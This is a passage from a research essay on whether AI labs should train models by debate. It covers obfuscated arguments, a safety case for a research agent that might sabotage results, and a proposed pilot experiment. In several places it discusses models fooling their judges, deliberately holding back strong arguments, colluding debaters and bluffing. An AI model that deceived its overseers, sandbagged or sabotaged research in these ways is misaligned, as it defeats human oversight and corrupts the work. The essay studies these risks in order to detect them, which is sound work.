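That change of objective isn't always enough. In another example, opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, while two debaters who cooperate to learn from the judge make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues conclude that cooperation deserves more attention. But it's hard to see how a lab could train models to cooperate in this way. The theory assumes that the debaters aim to find the truth, whereas a real model would have to acquire that aim from the judge's verdicts, and two cooperating models might work together to fool the judge.

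Their result about a judge who makes mistakes is more worrying. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers apart from a few errors, its error rate can eventually fall to about that of the feedback. In debate, errors in the feedback can do much more damage in some cases. If cooperating debaters would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. If d is 10, a hundred wrong verdicts could lead to something like a thousand wrong answers.

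Lechner and colleagues constructed these cases to show what can go wrong, so the cases aren't evidence of how often it will. In Google DeepMind's experiment, an opposing critic and a fallible judge did improve the model's answers. The theory is most useful as a warning not to assume that a game with an honest solution will produce honest models.

### What debate would have to be combined with

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, tried to work out what a company would need besides debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, doing what would take a person one or two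 weeks. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the data centre. Besides training the agent by debate, the company would need four things:

- Exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the model isn't holding back. A model could avoid certain strong counterarguments during training so that training never reinforces them. One possible test is to keep Alice fixed, train Bob further and see whether he starts winning much more often. Buhl and colleagues admit that they don't know how to get a robust guarantee.
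- An answer to obfuscated arguments. They rely on prover-estimator debate, and so on stable arguments.
- Good human input, without systematic errors for the model to exploit. They expect this to be one of the hardest parts.
- Continued training while the model is in use. Debates would cover every answer and action, and the company would keep updating the model on the results, so that it couldn't behave well in training and then drift.

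Even if all this works, it only limits how often the model goes wrong. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and at most 1% are bad, it takes at most ten bad actions. That is probably tolerable if sabotaging a project would take 50, but not if a single action could cause a disaster, because retraining the model afterwards would be too late. Buhl and colleagues therefore limit their case to low-stakes settings, where a few mistakes can't do unacceptable harm. The isolated data centre and the resets are meant to make the setting low-stakes, partly by preventing the agent from adding to its sabotage from one run to the next. The company would also hold several debates about each finished paper and use it only if it passed them all.

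Fixing one problem can bring back another. Prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination, so Alice could again change a word's meaning from one smaller claim to the next, as OpenAI's debater did with the iceberg. Nobody has yet combined the two. There is also little evidence that training will find the best strategies. Buhl and colleagues point to efficient methods for solving small games whose strategies fit in a table, but a language model's strategies don't fit in one. They also worry that a model's judgement about which research is promising may be hard to turn into an argument of reasonable length. They conclude that their safety case "is not strong with current techniques".

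### Are these refutations?

None of this work proves that debate can't give a lab a useful reward. The October lower bound comes closest, but it applies only to arguments in which small errors can overturn the conclusion. For robust arguments, the same paper has a protocol that works in theory. The learnability results are warnings about particular cases, and the gaps in the safety case are mostly work that nobody has done yet.

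The lower bound doesn't favour debate's rivals either. In the proof, Bob and the judge act as a single checker who can see the whole argument and ask Alice anything. A lone grader, or a grader with one critic, would seem to face the same limit if it tried to verify that argument by asking people about its steps. Barnes and Christiano had already said that obfuscation affects iterated amplification, in which a model answers a hard question by breaking it into easier ones. If the model breaks the question into parts it can't answer, a supervisor may be unable to tell the result from a good answer without checking everything. So Irving seems to be right that obfuscated arguments threaten all methods of scalable oversight.

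A lab could avoid the limit by not verifying the argument and trusting that a model trained on easier work will generalise well. Barnes and Christiano moved partly in this direction after 2020. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes discussed one such idea, imitative generalisation, as a supplement to debate. It is meant for knowledge that a model has picked up from patterns in data and can't justify step by step. A lab that takes this route avoids the problem of obfuscated arguments but gives up checking the conclusion.

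Obfuscation probably doesn't explain why debate has brought only small gains in training experiments, since those debates lasted two or three turns and concerned questions with fairly short solutions. The obfuscation problem may have discouraged researchers from going further, although Barnes and Christiano themselves recommended more theory and more experiments with models.

It is a bigger problem for anyone who expects debate to become most useful once AI takes on harder work. How big depends on how many of the important questions have robust arguments, which nobody has measured. A model needs only one robust argument, and it could sometimes make a fragile one more robust by adding independent evidence. But if a research plan will succeed only when fifty separate assumptions all hold, and nobody can tell which one is doubtful, no known form of debate can check the plan efficiently.

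## Which developments should make a lab reconsider debate?

Nobody has yet shown that training by debate works on research plans, where a lab might need it. A lab considering a return to debate should look for signs that its current graders are failing, that its models can debate well enough to help, and that no cheaper method would help as much. In the table, "too early" and "failed" stand for the two views of why labs left debate out, and the thresholds are rough suggestions.

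| What to measure | Result that would count | View it favours | Reading in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's approval and experts' ratings during training on a fuzzy task | Approval rises while experts' ratings fall | Too early | Seen in maths; no known public data on fuzzy tasks |
| Experts' success at finding errors in AI research | They miss a third of serious errors, or often disagree | Too early | They struggle with planted sabotage; little is known about honest errors |
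| Gap between a model and the older model that judges it | Verdicts get worse with each generation | Too early | Labs don't disclose it |
| Critic's accuracy compared with the judge's | Critic clearly better on the lab's own tasks | Too early | True of three model pairs out of five on code and logic |
| Debate training on a fuzzy task | Experts rate the model's work higher | Too early | No known test |
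| Critic's win rate without a word limit | Critic wins about as often as the work is wrong | Too early | Not met: the critic wins almost every time |
| Judge's accuracy as debates get longer | Still rising after four or more turns | Too early | Not met: accuracy falls after a couple of turns |
| Debate compared with one critique at equal cost | One critique does as well | Failed | It does with finished models; unclear in training |
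| Debate compared with a better grader, or with splitting the work into parts | The cheaper method does as well | Failed | Hardly tested |
| Behaviour on hard tasks after training on easy ones | Experts find it stays good | Failed | Mixed |

A lab shouldn't act on one row alone. If its graders are failing but it has no capable critic, it needs more research before it can use debate. If its graders still work, it can keep its current training methods even if it has a capable critic.

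### Are the present graders failing?

Irving told 80,000 Hours that he wished he could look up how good models are at tasks that can't be checked automatically, but he didn't know of a website that plots this. Even less public information exists on whether graders get worse while a model trains on such tasks. A lab can find out by having experts rate a random sample of outputs from several stages of a training run, without telling them which stage each came from, and comparing their ratings with the grader's.

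A lab may learn more from how a grader's accuracy changes during training than from its accuracy at the start. The weakened judge that Kenton and colleagues used in three-turn debates started out worse than the normal judge with two turns, but its verdicts deteriorated at about the same rate, which may be why the model ended up nearly as accurate. So a lab could probably accept a grader that is right 75% of the time throughout training, but it should worry more about one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, because the model has learned where that grader goes wrong.

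A lab doesn't need experts to notice some hints that a model is fooling its judge. As the baseline model in that study learned to fool its judge, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. But the weakened judge's assessments also kept getting shorter, even in debates, so a lab should treat shrinking assessments only as a reason to have experts check the work.

The experts may be wrong too. If two experts are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If each is right 75% of the time, they will agree on about 63%. Low agreement therefore suggests that the experts are unreliable, but high agreement is weaker evidence that they are reliable, because two people with the same training can overlook the same flaw. A lab can plant errors in the work to measure how many the experts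 miss, though planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

A lab can also imitate a future gap in ability by using an older judge than it needs to. If it normally has last year's model grade this year's, it could repeat a training run with a judge from two years ago and see whether the plain grader breaks down sooner and whether debate's lead grows. This would test the main prediction of the view that debate came too early. The imitation would be imperfect because two models from the same company share much of their design and training data, a concern Kenton and colleagues raise about their own judge.

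### Are the debaters good enough?

Comparing the critic with the judge takes little compute because it requires no training. The lab gives both models a few hundred pieces of work that it knows to be sound or flawed and counts how often each model classifies them correctly. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, debate helped only where the critic did clearly better than the judge.

Success on maths may not carry over to tasks without exact answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that on such tasks a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one. Their critic also learned to object to ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These objections seldom won a majority of the judge's votes. But a research plan contains far more ambiguities than a maths problem, and some objections to them would be fair.

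On the other hand, their maths task was harder for the judge in one respect. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and faulty reasoning can end in a correct answer. So even when Bob exposed a bad step, the judge might still have to solve the problem itself. A judge of research plans could reject a plan because it contained a flaw.

Longer critiques and debates would be more useful if the judge could evaluate them reliably. A lab could raise the word limit each time it gets a better judge, then check how often the critic wins. If experts think 30% of the work is flawed, the critic should win about 30% of the time, and one that wins 95% of the time is almost certainly fooling the judge. For longer debates, the lab could compare verdicts after two, four and eight turns by the same debaters.

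A safety case based on debate also needs evidence that training has converged, as Pfau explains in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*. Kenton and colleagues tested this by playing each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. One debater, Alice, seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training, and the other, Bob, after about 25%. Neither kept forgetting old skills as it learned new ones. A lab could run this test without an answer key, but training would also appear to have converged if the model were deliberately holding back strong arguments.

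### Would something cheaper do as well?

Debate is rarely compared fairly with a plain grader. It uses extra compute on a critique and often a reply, so the lab should give the plain grader as much compute, for instance for longer reasoning, more votes or retraining on the model's latest outputs that fooled it. In the 2026 image game, retraining the judge removed debate's advantage. If the same happened with language models on tasks without clear right answers, that would strongly support the view that debate failed.

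Splitting the grading is harder to assess. A grader might check each claim in a report separately and combine the scores. Kenton and colleagues had little success when they made Alice write in numbered steps, but the same judge still read the whole solution, so they hardly tested splitting the grading.

The simplest alternative to debate is to do nothing special. According to Pfau, labs usually train models on tasks where a program can check the work, use them on tasks where it can't, and hope this works. Irving described evidence for and against this approach to 80,000 Hours. Models trained on insecure code began to praise dictators, but in a recent OpenAI study, training on good behaviour also spread to other situations. A lab could train a model only on easy research questions and have experts grade its answers to much harder ones. If the answers stayed honest over a wide gap in difficulty,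 and did so again with the next two generations of models, the lab would have good reason not to use debate, at least until its models took on superhuman work.

### A pilot that a lab could run

Most rows of the table lack data from fuzzy tasks, and a lab could fill several of them with one experiment. All the numbers in the following design are invented but meant to be realistic.

The model receives the code, data and results of a small machine-learning experiment and writes a page on what the results show. A typical mistake would be to conclude that a new method makes models more honest when some of the test questions had leaked into the training data. Experts pass a page if it mentions any serious flaw and draws no important conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. The judge, last year's model, sees the same material as the writer, so debaters can't win just by quoting something hidden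 from the judge.

The lab needs two sets of labeled experiments. For tuning, researchers plant flaws in some of 200 experiments, which takes two hours per experiment. For the final test, two experts independently spend four hours on each of 165 other experiments and write down what the results support. Researchers may not use the test set to choose any prompt or setting.

Every arm of the pilot starts from the same model:

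- In the first arm, the judge grades the page alone. It may reason for longer, vote more often and retrain on the tuning set.
- In the second, the judge also reads one critique. The critic earns its reward for identifying planted flaws correctly, much as OpenAI trained CriticGPT, and gains nothing by winning.
- In the third, the critic earns more when the judge rejects the page, and the writer may reply once. The team sets the word limits on the tuning set.

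The second arm needs a trained critic for a fair comparison, because Kenton and colleagues got no benefit from critics that stayed fixed while Alice learned. All three arms get the same total compute, including the judge's, and the same number of trial runs for tuning. The team should also compare the arms at points where training has changed the writer by about the same amount. Otherwise debate might look safer only because its model learned more slowly.

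An expert has to read every new page in this pilot, whereas a maths problem needs only one answer key. With two training runs per arm and checks at three stages, the experts have 2,970 pages to grade, which would take about 740 hours at 15 minutes a page. They would also need 1,320 hours to study the test experiments and 400 for the planted flaws. The total is about 2,460 hours of expert time, which would cost roughly $370,000 at $150 an hour, excluding compute.

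The size of the test determines what the lab can learn from it. If a share p of the pages passes, the number of pages each arm needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference d is about

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

If 70% of pages pass, detecting a ten-point difference takes about 330 pages per arm, which two runs on 165 experiments provide. Detecting a two-point difference, like the gap between the peaks in the maths study, would take about 8,200. The pilot therefore can't measure a small improvement, but it can show whether the plain grader's model has got much worse by the end of training while the debate model has not, as happened in maths. The formula also doesn't account for differences between training runs, so if the two runs in an arm end with very different pass rates, the lab needs more runs.

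The team should write down its stopping rules in advance:

1. Before training, compare the critic with the judge on the tuning set. If the critic isn't at least five points more accurate, postpone the debate arm.
2. If the critic wins more than 90% of its debates at the first check while experts pass most of the pages, stop and change the word limit or the judge's instructions. If it happens again, count it as a loss for debate.
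3. At the end, continue with debate only if experts pass at least seven points more of its pages than of either rival's. Chance alone would seldom produce a lead that large with 330 pages. If one critique does about as well as debate and both beat the plain grader, use the critique.
4. If the plain grader's model never gets worse, the task was too easy to need debate. Try one harder task, and if the grader holds up there too, shelve debate for a year.

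The last rule limits how often anyone can explain away a defeat by saying the task was too easy. The team should also test each model's honesty before and after training, in case the debate model has learned to bluff.

The team would do better to keep test experiments on which the experts disagree, because those are probably the hardest ones, where debate is most likely to help or to mislead. A third expert could settle the disagreements, and the team could report these experiments separately.

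### How long can a lab wait?

A lab that waits for clear evidence that its graders are failing may have too little time left to build an alternative. RLHF took about five years to get from its first failed trial on language to InstructGPT. Nobody knows how long debate would take, but the critic tends to win by writing more, which suggests that debate needs a lot of tuning.

Progress has also sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence, although Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's judgment that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple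 were 1.3 or 3, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Suppose a lab expects to need debate in 18 months at the old pace of progress, and building it takes a year. The lab can wait six months to start. If progress is twice as fast, it will need debate in nine months and should have started three months ago. Faster progress also widens the gap between a model and an older judge. If a lab has each model graded by one that is a year older, the judge is now as far behind on well-specified tasks as a judge two years older would have been before.

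METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, while debate is meant for tasks without them. Irving guesses that AI skills on these fuzzier tasks will lag by less than a few years. If they lag by much more, the lab has more time than this arithmetic implies.

Labs may also notice a signal late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A slow decline in the quality of research plans would be much easier to miss than that threshold, which Anthropic had defined in advance and was watching for.

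AI help should speed up work on debate as well. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that Anthropic's researchers must be working about ten times as fast for overall progress to double, but calls the figure very uncertain. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better methods, so doubling it requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. In a simple model where researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up four to nine times. Cotra's estimate is higher because new ideas get harder to find.

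By the same square-root rule, ten times the labour would make a debate project about 3.2 times faster, so a year's work would take a little under four months. That would remove much of the urgency if the debate team got the same models and computing power as everyone else. But expert grading, which takes up a large part of the pilot, would not speed up this way.

A lab can afford to run the pilot before it is sure that it needs debate. It can put off the expensive engineering for the full system until it has the pilot's results.

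### What a slowdown would make affordable

Irving thinks labs could use methods that take two to ten times as long during a temporary pause of at least a few months, shortly before they train a very dangerous model. If a model's reinforcement learning normally takes 30 days, a method that takes twice as long adds 30 days, and one that takes ten times as long adds 270. A 90-day pause would allow time for a method that takes up to four times as long.

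It isn't clear where debate falls in that range. Google DeepMind quartered the learning rate and halved the batch size in its experiment. If those changes slowed learning in proportion, debate would take about eight times as long, but that is a crude guess.

Amodei, one of debate's inventors, has proposed something milder in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects a pause but wants to limit how fast AI contributes to its own development. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) describes the main mechanism, in which a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for internal AI research and development.

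This wait would do less for debate than Irving's pause because it starts after training ends. A lab that spends an extra 30 days training by debate and then waits 60 days is still 30 days behind a rival that used a plain grader and waited just as long. With a cap on how fast capabilities may rise, however, a lab that would otherwise reach the cap early could train more slowly and lose nothing.

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), annawang suggests that companies should be allowed to use a new model only for safety testing during the delay, though they could keep training it. A lab could therefore use that time for debate training, but changing the model would restart the delay. If the lab left the model unchanged, it could at least have experts look for errors that its graders had missed. Ten experts could grade the 990 pages from the pilot's final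 stage in about 25 hours each.

In a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), Anthropic commits, so far, to waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make future models more capable. Safety research is still allowed during that time, so a debate team could have two weeks with the newest model while capability researchers do without it. That is long enough to compare a critic with a judge, but too short for much training.

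Gould and Bostock use a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. An extra 126 days would be about enough for the debate project if AI speeds it up as much as Cotra's figures imply, and about a third of the time it needs otherwise. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. With that much time, labs could use even the slowest methods in Irving's range, and could also wait for theorists to make more progress on obfuscated arguments.

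### The case for improving what labs already use

Someone who expects very capable AI soon can draw the opposite conclusion about timing. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median date for superintelligence without a slowdown at perhaps early 2028 and favours work that can produce results within six to twelve months. Jurkovic recommends that technical staff at the labs help outside assessors above all. Jurkovic also wants some people to work on aligning and controlling the first automated researchers, and wants labs to be more willing to give up capability for safety, for example to keep models' written reasoning readable. Jurkovic doesn't discuss debate, but a method that has never been used to train a released model is a poor fit for that schedule.

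The people who would build debate also improve graders, tests and monitors. A better test for cheating on code, or a grader that stops rewarding length, helps in the next training run. A year of work on debate might produce a system that helps with only a few kinds of research, and only until a critic finds a new way to fool the judge. If debate also needs several times as much computing power, the lab gives up other training runs that might have made the model safer.

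These are good reasons not to make debate the main source of reward now. They are weaker reasons against a pilot, which needs a small team for a few months, and they hardly apply to the pilot's test set. A lab that never trains on debates would still need expert labels on fuzzy work to find out whether its current graders are failing, and it could use the same labels to improve the graders.
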